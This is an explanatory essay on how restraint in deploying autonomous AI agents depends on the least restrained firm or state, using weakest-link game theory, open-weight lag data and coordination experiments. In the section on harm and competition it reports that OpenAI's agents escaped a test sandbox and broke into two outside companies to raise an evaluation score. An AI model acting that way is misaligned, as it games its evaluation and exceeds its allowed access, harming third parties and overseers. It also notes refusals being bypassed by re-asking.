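# How restraint on autonomous AI agents depends on the least restrained actor

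## What does it mean that one actor can undo everyone's restraint?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps, with little or no human approval of each one. Where a chatbot would only suggest a flight, an agent can open the airline's site, pick a seat and pay for it. Many firms, laboratories and states can build or use such systems. Some hold back because they doubt the systems are safe enough to run with so little supervision. An actor that holds back can lose customers, revenue or military advantage if another does not, so restraint across the whole group may last only as long as its least willing member holds back.

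### Agents, restraint and the actors who choose

Researchers have never agreed on what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions: OpenAI's stresses doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses language models that direct their own processes and choose their own tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applies a more practical test. To be included, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, work towards a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and handle tasks that the user had only loosely described.

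How much autonomy an agent has is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can have, from operator, who drives the work, to observer, who only watches. It shows how a developer could build an agent for any of the five with the same model, tools and task. So an actor can limit an agent's autonomy without reducing its capability.

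Restraint means that an actor chooses not to build, release or deploy agents above some level of autonomy, though it could. It can start with a decision not to train a model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A developer can also train a model and keep it back. The critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company did this with its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

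Once a model is in use, restraint depends on what it is permitted to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes setting an "allowed autonomy level" for what an organisation lets an agent do, regardless of what the agent is able to do, and never letting that level exceed the accountability the organisation will accept. The developer can also require a human to approve actions. Some of the coding agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ask before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logins and payments.

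An actor is any firm, laboratory, state or independent developer able to make these choices for itself. This includes many more than the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Nearly all of the 30 products in the Index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, but the firms that build on those models decide much about permissions and approvals. Seven of the 30 publish the code of their agent framework, so anyone can copy it and change the settings. An employer deciding whether to hand a department's work to agents is also an actor.

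An actor defects when it deploys agents with more autonomy than the others are allowing, whether or not anyone promised to stay within that limit. Defecting in this sense doesn't imply bad faith, since a firm may go further because it sincerely thinks its rivals are too cautious.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

How much damage a defector does depends on how separate efforts combine into a shared result. Suppose three developers put efforts of 9, 8 and 2 into holding back. These made-up numbers illustrate the difference between three rules that economists use for public goods, or benefits that everyone shares.

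| Rule | Shared result of 9, 8 and 2 | If the 2 rises to 5 | If the 9 rises to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: g₁ + g₂ + g₃ | 19 | 22 | 22 |
| Minimum, or weakest link: min(g₁, g₂, g₃) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Maximum, or best shot: max(g₁, g₂, g₃) | 9 | 9 | 12 |

If the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's effort, extra effort by any developer helps equally. If it depends on the minimum, extra effort by the most careful developer changes nothing, because only the least careful developer's effort counts. If it depends on the maximum, the least careful developer hardly matters.

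Something like each rule applies in AI. If agents flood the internet with spam, each developer that restrains its own agents reduces the total by its own share. A safety technique that one laboratory invents and publishes is closer to a best shot, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts on other companies adopting such techniques. The minimum applies where a single badly supervised agent could damage something that everybody depends on. Restraint on agents is therefore a weakest-link good only for some harms.

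The standard example of the weakest link comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 imagined Anarchia, a low island prone to flooding. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four landowners, each of whom builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone's land. If three owners build high, the fourth does best to build high too, since a low dyke would flood their own land. Hirshleifer expected this incentive to save the island. But if one owner is going to build low, the other three waste their labour by building high, so everyone building low is just as stable as everyone building high.

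According to the blog post, people in experiments usually end up at the worse outcome. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players move one after another and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that the island story overlooks an option. A landowner who is worried about flooding can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side. In Brooks's version, where two owners share a square island, each would have to build three sides' worth of dyke instead of two, but would then stay dry whatever the neighbour did. Similarly, a company or state could harden its own networks against other people's agents. It would spend more than if everyone had held back, but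 its safety would no longer depend on the least restrained actor. It is uncertain how well such protection would work against capable agents, and it would not stop a company from losing customers to a less cautious rival.

### Harm and competition

A defector can matter because its agents do damage. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually causes harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can break into a website by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Neither company had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Because the agents were under test, a promise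 to hold back releases would not have protected either company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argues that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he says that milder incidents of this kind have happened at Anthropic too.

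One actor can also undo everyone's restraint without an accident. If the defector's agents work well and win it customers, revenue or military advantage, the actors that were holding back may loosen their own rules to keep up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how, when one actor accelerates, its competitors must accelerate too or lose their position. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies cutting planned safety evaluations short after a rival announces a breakthrough. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected competition to push firms into releasing models even when they privately thought that serious harm was probable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that government officials could also come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling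 behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

When a defector does harm directly, the careful developers keep making efforts of 9 and 8, and everyone bears the consequences of the defector's 2. Competition lowers the careful developers' own efforts, say to 4 and 3. The minimum is still 2, but the sum drops from 19 to 9, so there is a loss even for harms that simply add up across developers. Competition is therefore the more general worry, and the main subject here, because it can undo restraint even where no single agent is dangerous enough to matter alone.

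*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how much of the danger comes from competition. Laboratories divide their effort between research and safety as they race for a prize, and each one's research adds to a hazard they all share. In the model, racing gives a 75.0 percent chance of catastrophe, against 4.1 percent when a common rule sets every laboratory's research share for their joint benefit. Removing the contest for the prize, with everything else unchanged, closes more than nine-tenths of that gap. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they give a reason to look closely at the contest. In the same model, one laboratory that holds back alone achieves far less than the common rule.

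### What the competitive claim needs

One actor's defection leads the others to defect only under four conditions, any of which may not hold: the defector gains by it, the others can see the gain, they lose something by waiting, and the defector is large enough for its success to hurt them.

There is some evidence that loosening restraint brings gains. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that its coding agent would by default stop asking users to approve each action and have an automated check review the actions instead. Business customers who used this mode shipped about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) than those who didn't. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the teams that adopted the mode may already have been busier. Anthropic also reports that the check is at least as safe as users clicking "approve", so more autonomy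 need not mean more danger. Loosening restraint can also backfire. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause its own model training.

Visibility is less consistent. Anyone can see a rival's new product, but a company that uses agents internally can keep quiet about how freely they run. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their survey. A competitor might notice that a firm is getting faster without knowing that looser agents are the reason, and so have nothing to copy. It might also wrongly suspect that a rival has loosened its agents, and loosen its own in response. Restraint is just as hard to see from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the only evidence for the delayed training run's original date, or for the delay itself, comes from Anthropic's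 own documents.

Perfect visibility alone would not restore restraint. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents an economic model of companies replacing workers. The firms in it can all see exactly how automation cuts workers' income, and therefore the spending that the firms depend on, but they still automate more than would be best for them jointly.

The most disputed condition is whether rivals lose by waiting. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay, according to WPXI. But *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that a major index was adding the stock at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy it, so the rise is very weak evidence of whether investors rewarded caution.

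Amodei does think that one company's caution can influence its competitors. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, and he acknowledges in the same essay that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that no actor is sure to race to build artificial general intelligence, and that an actor who refrains makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. It leaves open what to do about an opponent who will race no matter what, which is the hard case for anyone who fears the least restrained actor.

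A less restrained actor may also be too small to make others follow. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, carried on by itself once a user had started it, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Comet had not, by then, led OpenAI to drop its approvals. Perhaps it had taken too few of OpenAI's customers to matter, but a survey of one point in time cannot show the reason or what happened later. Small size is much less reassuring when the concern is direct harm, because an agent does not need a large market share to break into a computer.

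People inside the leading companies say that the pressure is real. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies on its site, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, alongside the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement concerns the automation of AI research, which is narrower than the deployment of agents in general. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These statements are good evidence of what these people believe about their rivals, but weaker evidence that the companies could not have held back. It is also convenient for a company to believe that it cannot stop alone, and Anthropic's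 delay four months after the statement was a unilateral step, though a small one.

How do the number of actors who can build or deploy autonomous agents, and the differences between them, affect whether restraint can hold? Is restraint easier when only a few actors can do this?

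## Who decides how autonomous an AI agent is?

Suppose a programmer leaves a coding agent to work overnight. The programmer chose not to watch it, but other people had already settled much of what it could do alone. A cloud company supplied the computing power. A developer decided what length of task to train the model for. Another company wrote the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. The programmer's employer gave the agent its passwords. Any of these actors could have made the agent less autonomous, so how many must hold back depends on which of them one counts.

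### Six layers

The table separates two kinds of model developer. Most frontier developers keep their best models on their own or a partner's servers and sell access. Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it.

| Layer | What it controls | Rough number of actors |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Computing power to train and run models | A handful |
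| Frontier developers | Training for long tasks, access to the model, monitoring of its use | About 5 |
| Open-weight developers | Training for long tasks, and whether to publish the model | At least 6 |
| Scaffold builders | Tools, memory, default permissions, approval steps | Dozens of well-known products, plus anyone who can program |
| Deploying firms | Passwords, data, logs, rules on when a person must approve | Probably many thousands |
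| End users | The task, the approvals they click, how long they leave the agent alone | Probably millions |

Few companies sell computing power on the scale that frontier models need. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, through its own service, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic's models run on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) notes that each of the two clouds sets its own schedule for retiring them. A supplier can therefore cut off a model or a developer, which may matter a great deal if concentrated capability makes restraint easier. But it has little control over finer choices, such as whether an agent asks before deleting a file.

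The count of developers comes from a table of recent models and their makers published by Epoch AI, a research organisation. It includes five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai). In May 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other on Epoch's capability index, so none of the four could have kept a capability scarce for long on its own. All four Chinese companies have published model weights, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done so for some of their weaker models, so the same company can appear in two rows of the table.

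Some scaffold builders also develop models. Fortune (2026) listed four main rivals to Cursor, a popular coding tool, and three belonged to companies that train frontier models: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules. The fourth was Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The AI Agent Index covers only a sample of 30 prominent products, and an independent developer can release a scaffold with no approval steps.

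The last two numbers are order-of-magnitude guesses. OpenAI sells Astra to everyone on its paid ChatGPT plans, from individuals to large companies, and each customer decides what to hand over to it and how closely to watch it.

The number of actors who decide how autonomous an agent is ranges from about five, for frontier developers, to millions, for users. The larger numbers are not necessarily alarming, because an agent can work unsupervised only if someone at every layer allows it. If all five frontier developers refused to provide a model capable of a week's unsupervised work, millions of willing users would have nothing to run, unless they could get such a model elsewhere or reach the same capability by giving a weaker model a better scaffold.

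### The case that the model decides

An agent that works alone for hours has to notice its own mistakes and keep to a plan, and a weak model fails at this no matter how much freedom it has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the model must carry out without help. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI paper, reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and no permission setting would have taken it further. AISI cautions that it cannot tell from this test whether such a stall comes from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to sustain a long plan.

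A developer that hosts its own model can also decide who uses it and for how long. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying customers, and it scheduled the original GPT-5 family for removal from its API on 11 December 2026. A firm that has built an agent on a hosted model loses access to that model when the developer retires it. According to TecAdmin, requests to a retired model fail or, with some Google models, go to a newer model that may behave differently.

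The most public use of this power in 2026 was against Cursor, a tool that let programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would give Cursor no new models and would stop supplying the existing ones on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It adds that OpenAI felt "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra.

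The planned cutoff would have affected the most autonomous uses most. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key. The key would have worked for chat and agent requests, but not for Cursor's background agents, cloud agents or automations, the features that run unattended. OpenAI didn't present this as a safety measure, and it may just be how Cursor handles keys. Still, it shows that a developer can shut off some kinds of unsupervised use without shutting off the model.

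A refusal by one developer stops an agent only if the others refuse too. Cursor's users could have moved their agents from OpenAI's models to others within the same tool. Cursor also offered Anthropic's Claude and models of its own, and Fortune had reported in June that SpaceX was training another one jointly with Cursor. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* reports that Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5 percent, though he had an obvious interest in making the loss sound small.

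OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, received the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In August OpenAI had wanted to keep Astra from SpaceX, so it completely reversed itself on the most important point.

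In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, though the companies disclosed no financial terms and few details of the protections. The threat to leave may have won those protections. OpenAI may also have wanted the sales. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's conjecture that OpenAI was reluctant to abandon a popular tool while trying to raise revenue before going public. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

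The case is good evidence that a developer can threaten a scaffold builder, but weaker evidence that it will use this power to limit autonomy. OpenAI complained about broken contracts, and Cursor competes with OpenAI's Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the August announcement as turning access to models into a competitive weapon. A developer that denies a competitor access in order to weaken it has no particular reason to deny access to a customer that gives its agents too much autonomy.

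### The case that the scaffold decides

The same model can be far more capable in one scaffold than in another. The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two scaffolds. Its best score was 62.7 percent in the first and 99.9 percent in the second, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

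The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model. The model can keep notes it writes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record of a game when it grows too long.

Memory probably makes the difference. OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old moves instead, Sol's score on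 the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had a strong incentive to find a setup that favored its model, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later supported the same conclusion.

The scaffold even mattered more than the model's reasoning effort, which ARC Prize could set anywhere from "none" to "max". At "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than its score at "max" in the Standard harness. The better runs were usually cheaper too. For example, the run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, while the one that scored 62.7 percent cost $26,098.

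Restraint also depends on people who never train a model, because they can still make an agent considerably more capable. For example, a developer could release a model after tests suggested that it lost track of what it was doing on long tasks, and a customer could then fix that by giving it better memory.

Changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed made an even larger difference, with Sol scoring 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, so the comparison doesn't show that the scaffold matters more than the model. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compare Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, although those scores came from different harnesses. More scaffolding also doesn't always help. In a competition on the same benchmark, ARC Prize found that one winning entry, built on a template for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, did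 best with all its extra components switched off.

It also doesn't show that outsiders can make such gains without the developer's help. The Provider Adapter harness depends on OpenAI's servers to preserve reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, and OpenAI could withdraw that feature or offer it only to customers it trusts. A capable enough model may also be able to supply part of its own scaffold. Astra wrote planners, search programs and persistent notes for each game when ARC Prize let it run its own code.

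Above all, both scores measure ability rather than permission. The games are closed and predictable, no human approves moves in either harness, and a bad move causes no damage. An agent in a real company might have Astra's full ability and still have to ask before every payment. The scaffold builder writes that rule and can loosen it without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it changed the default in Claude Code.

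The model limits how much an agent can do alone, while the scaffold determines how close it gets to that limit and how often a person intervenes. With a hosted model, the developer has more control because it can make its terms a condition of access, as OpenAI did with SpaceX. If the model is open-weight, the people who build and run the scaffold can do as they like.

### How soon a capability leaves the frontier

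A frontier developer's refusal therefore binds others only until someone publishes a model that is about as good. Researchers measure this delay as the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page, applies this method to a widely used index of benchmark scores. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, came out 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach its level. By then the best closed model scored nine points higher, so the delay measures how long only closed models had that level of ability, not how far open-weight models were behind the best closed model.

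In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight models since January had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months. That is eight points on Epoch's aggregate capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but Epoch's range of uncertainty ran from 148 to 159, and the top of that range is just below the score of the best closed model at the time.

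AISI tested only hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, a model from nearly seven months earlier. The longer lag is more relevant to autonomous agents because it comes from a test of sustained work without help, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks.

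CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2 with American models across several fields and rated it equal to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has the newest estimates, including one that uses a separate index of hacking ability and another that tests visual reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
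|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability index | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Overall benchmark index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
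| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Every estimate falls between three and seven months. The shortest come from broad indexes, possibly because developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch's overall figure rose from three months to four, while AISI's fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch's October figure for hacking is higher than the bottom of AISI's July range, but the two used different tests and models. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

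### What five developers could buy by waiting

Suppose that on 1 January the five American frontier developers could each release an agent able to do a week's work unsupervised, but all agree to hold it back for a year. An open-weight developer outside the agreement carries on as before. It would publish an equally capable model on 1 May with Epoch's four-month lag, or on 1 August with a seven-month lag.

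For four to seven months, the agreement keeps anyone outside the laboratories from running such an agent. Once an open-weight model with the same ability appears, the five developers lose customers to it for the remaining five to eight months, and the agreement withholds only their own agents. That still does some good if the harm from agents adds up across developers, but not if one badly supervised agent can do the damage.

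By then the replacement may also be harder to control than the agents that the five held back. AISI explains that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor every user, ban the abusive ones or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because others can often reverse that training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. If the five had released their agents in January, customers could at least have chosen a monitored version, though the open-weight one would still have arrived in May.

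The value of the delay depends on how people use it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers get something similar. If the five keep their agents from everyone, defenders can't use those agents to make repairs during the delay. If the five gave early access only to security teams, defenders could use the agents, which would stay off the general market just as long. As an example of what can happen after the delay, Epoch reported in October that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

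The agreement itself might also lengthen or shorten the four to seven months. That lag was measured while frontier developers were releasing their models, and other companies can train on a released model's outputs, a method called distillation. If the five release nothing, the open-weight developer has less to copy and may need longer. But customers who leave the five would bring it money for training. It might also decide not to publish its weights. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, offered its Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a paid service, so at that level, too, a handful of companies choose whether to hold back.

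If a developer publishes a model, anyone who can run it can decide how autonomous to make it. Running it need not cost much. AISI estimated that one run of its long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro did not get as far. A large model may still need rented computers, which leaves cloud companies some control for a while. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. Someone who can run a model on their own computer needs no permission from a developer or a cloud company, and their copy will keep working even if the developer later regrets publishing it.

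## When is holding back each actor's best choice?

Suppose a company has built an agent that can work for a week without supervision, and must decide this month whether to release it. Several rivals with similar agents face the same decision, and no company knows what the others will choose. The company's best choice depends on how much it would gain by releasing alone and how confident it is that the others will wait. A small model lets us examine these two factors separately.

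### Four payoffs

Each actor either holds back or deploys, and gets one of four payoffs.

| | Every other actor holds back | At least one other actor deploys |
|---|---|---|
| This actor holds back | V | −r |
| This actor deploys | d | 0 |

V is what an actor gets if everyone holds back, such as more time to fix security weaknesses and a lower risk of disaster. An actor that deploys while everyone else holds back gets d, which includes the customers it wins, minus its own share of any harm its agents do. An actor that holds back while somebody else deploys loses r, which for a company is mostly lost business. Deploying after restraint has broken has a payoff of 0. This is only the reference point for the other payoffs, so everyone could still be far worse off than they are today.

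If an actor is certain the others will hold back, it gets V by holding back too and d by deploying, so it does best to hold back if V ≥ d. If this condition holds for every actor, restraint by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

A single actor that prefers to deploy can lead all the others to deploy, even if they would hold back otherwise. Suppose there are ten actors and V is 10 for all of them, while d is 6 for nine and 11 for the tenth. The tenth does better by deploying if the others hold back. The other nine expect this and deploy too, because each would lose r by waiting. All ten end up with 0 when they could each have had 10. Even with a d of only 6, the tenth would make the same choice if it thought the danger was exaggerated and put V at 3.

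Even if V exceeds d for every actor, the actors may not hold back. Everyone deploying is also an equilibrium, because an actor that waited alone would get −r instead of 0.

### How much confidence restraint takes

Let p be the chance an actor gives to all the others holding back. Holding back is then worth pV − (1 − p)r on average, and deploying is worth pd. Holding back is at least as good when

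p ≥ r / (V − d + r).

With V = 10, d = 6 and r = 4, the actor holds back only if p is at least 4/8, or 0.5. Suppose it thinks each of the others will hold back with probability 0.9, independently. In a group of seven, the chance that all six others hold back is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. Holding back is then worth 3.44 and deploying 3.19, so the actor holds back. In a group of eight, with the same payoffs and the same reliability, the chance falls to 0.48. Holding back is then worth 2.70 and deploying 2.87, so the actor deploys.

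The cut-off depends on the made-up numbers. If each of the others held back with probability 0.91 instead of 0.9, restraint would make sense with eight actors too. Restraint would also be safer if the actors' decisions tended to match, perhaps because they all answer to the same regulator. But the actors' doubts can reinforce each other. Once an actor in the group of eight works out that the others have reason to deploy, it should no longer assume that each of them will hold back with probability 0.9.

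The next table keeps V at 10 and each other actor's reliability at 0.9, and varies the other two payoffs.

| d, from defecting alone | r, lost by waiting while others deploy | Confidence needed | Largest group in which holding back makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.29 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | No level is enough | None |
| 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 16 |

Reducing the loss from waiting can therefore help even if defection stays just as tempting. A developer might do this by keeping a finished agent ready to release within days of a rival's. This would probably also reduce what the rival gains by going first. But building the agent creates a risk that someone will misuse or steal it.

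### Where the weakest-link comparison fails

On Hirshleifer's island, d is 0, because an owner who is the only one to build a low dike gets the same flood as if everyone had built low. Nobody gains by building lower than the rest, and the only obstacle to building high is doubt about what the others will do.

Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, prove a general version. The group's ceiling is the smallest amount that any member would contribute if that member alone supplied the good. Every common level from zero up to that ceiling is an equilibrium, and every member, including the least willing one, prefers the higher levels in that range to the lower ones.

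Competition over AI agents fits this case when an actor that deploys alone gets no more than it would if everyone deployed. For example, a developer might believe that its agent would probably escape its control and wreck networks the developer depends on. It would then have no reason to deploy first, though it might still deploy if it expected a rival to do so anyway.

The comparison fails when the defector makes a private gain. A landowner who skimps on a dyke doesn't win the neighbours' customers, but a company that releases a more autonomous agent may well win its competitors' customers. So d is above 0 in most commercial competition over agents. If d is still below V, the actors need more confidence in each other than the islanders would. If d is above V for even one actor, confidence can't help, and restraint requires somebody to change the payoffs. Nobody has measured V or d for a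 real AI company. Each company's V depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks agents are, and the companies disagree about that.

Private information can reduce contributions even when no player gains from defecting. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link game in which each player knows only their own cost of contributing. Contributing nothing is always an equilibrium, and even the best equilibrium is inefficient. Players with low costs contribute less than they would like because they suspect that someone else's cost is high.

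In one of Barbieri and Malueg's examples, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the expected level of the public good is 1 minus the number of players times the average cost. If the average cost is 1/11, the expected level is 0.82 for two players and only 0.09 for ten. Barbieri and Malueg also consider a scheme in which the players report their costs and everyone contributes the amount that the highest-cost player prefers. By their method, the ten players could then expect 0.5, so most of the gap between 0.09 and the best level they could all accept comes from not knowing each other's costs.

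Nobody gains by lying in that scheme, because no player wants to contribute less than the others. But an AI developer that stood to gain from defecting could say it was willing to hold back, wait for the others to do so, and then deploy.

### Large groups and small ones

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested the pure weakest-link case on undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to anyone. The student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose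 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

The four-payoff model describes a student's choice between 7 and 1 when V and r are both 60 cents and d is 0. The student should choose 7 only if the chance that nobody else will choose 1 is at least 50 percent. If the student thinks each other student has a 90 percent chance of not choosing 1, that chance is well above the threshold in a pair, but in a group of 15 the chance that none of the other 14 will choose 1 is only 23 percent.

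In groups of 14 to 16, the students' efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72 percent of the students had dropped to 1. When the same two students played together throughout, 90 percent reached 7 within seven rounds. When students changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend, so playing in pairs wasn't enough by itself to produce high effort. Fixed partners could also respond to each other's past choices.

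Another treatment removed the cost of effort, so a student who chose 7 lost nothing if somebody else chose 1, and r was 0. In the same large groups, 84 percent chose 7 in the first round and 96 percent did so by the fifth. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 percent dropped to 1 within five rounds. Crawford concludes that the students had understood the game all along, and that uncertainty about what others would choose had caused the collapse. The result also suggests that trust built under easy conditions may not last, since several rounds of nearly perfect cooperation ended after a 10-cent cost returned.

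Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several studies that used versions of the same game.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

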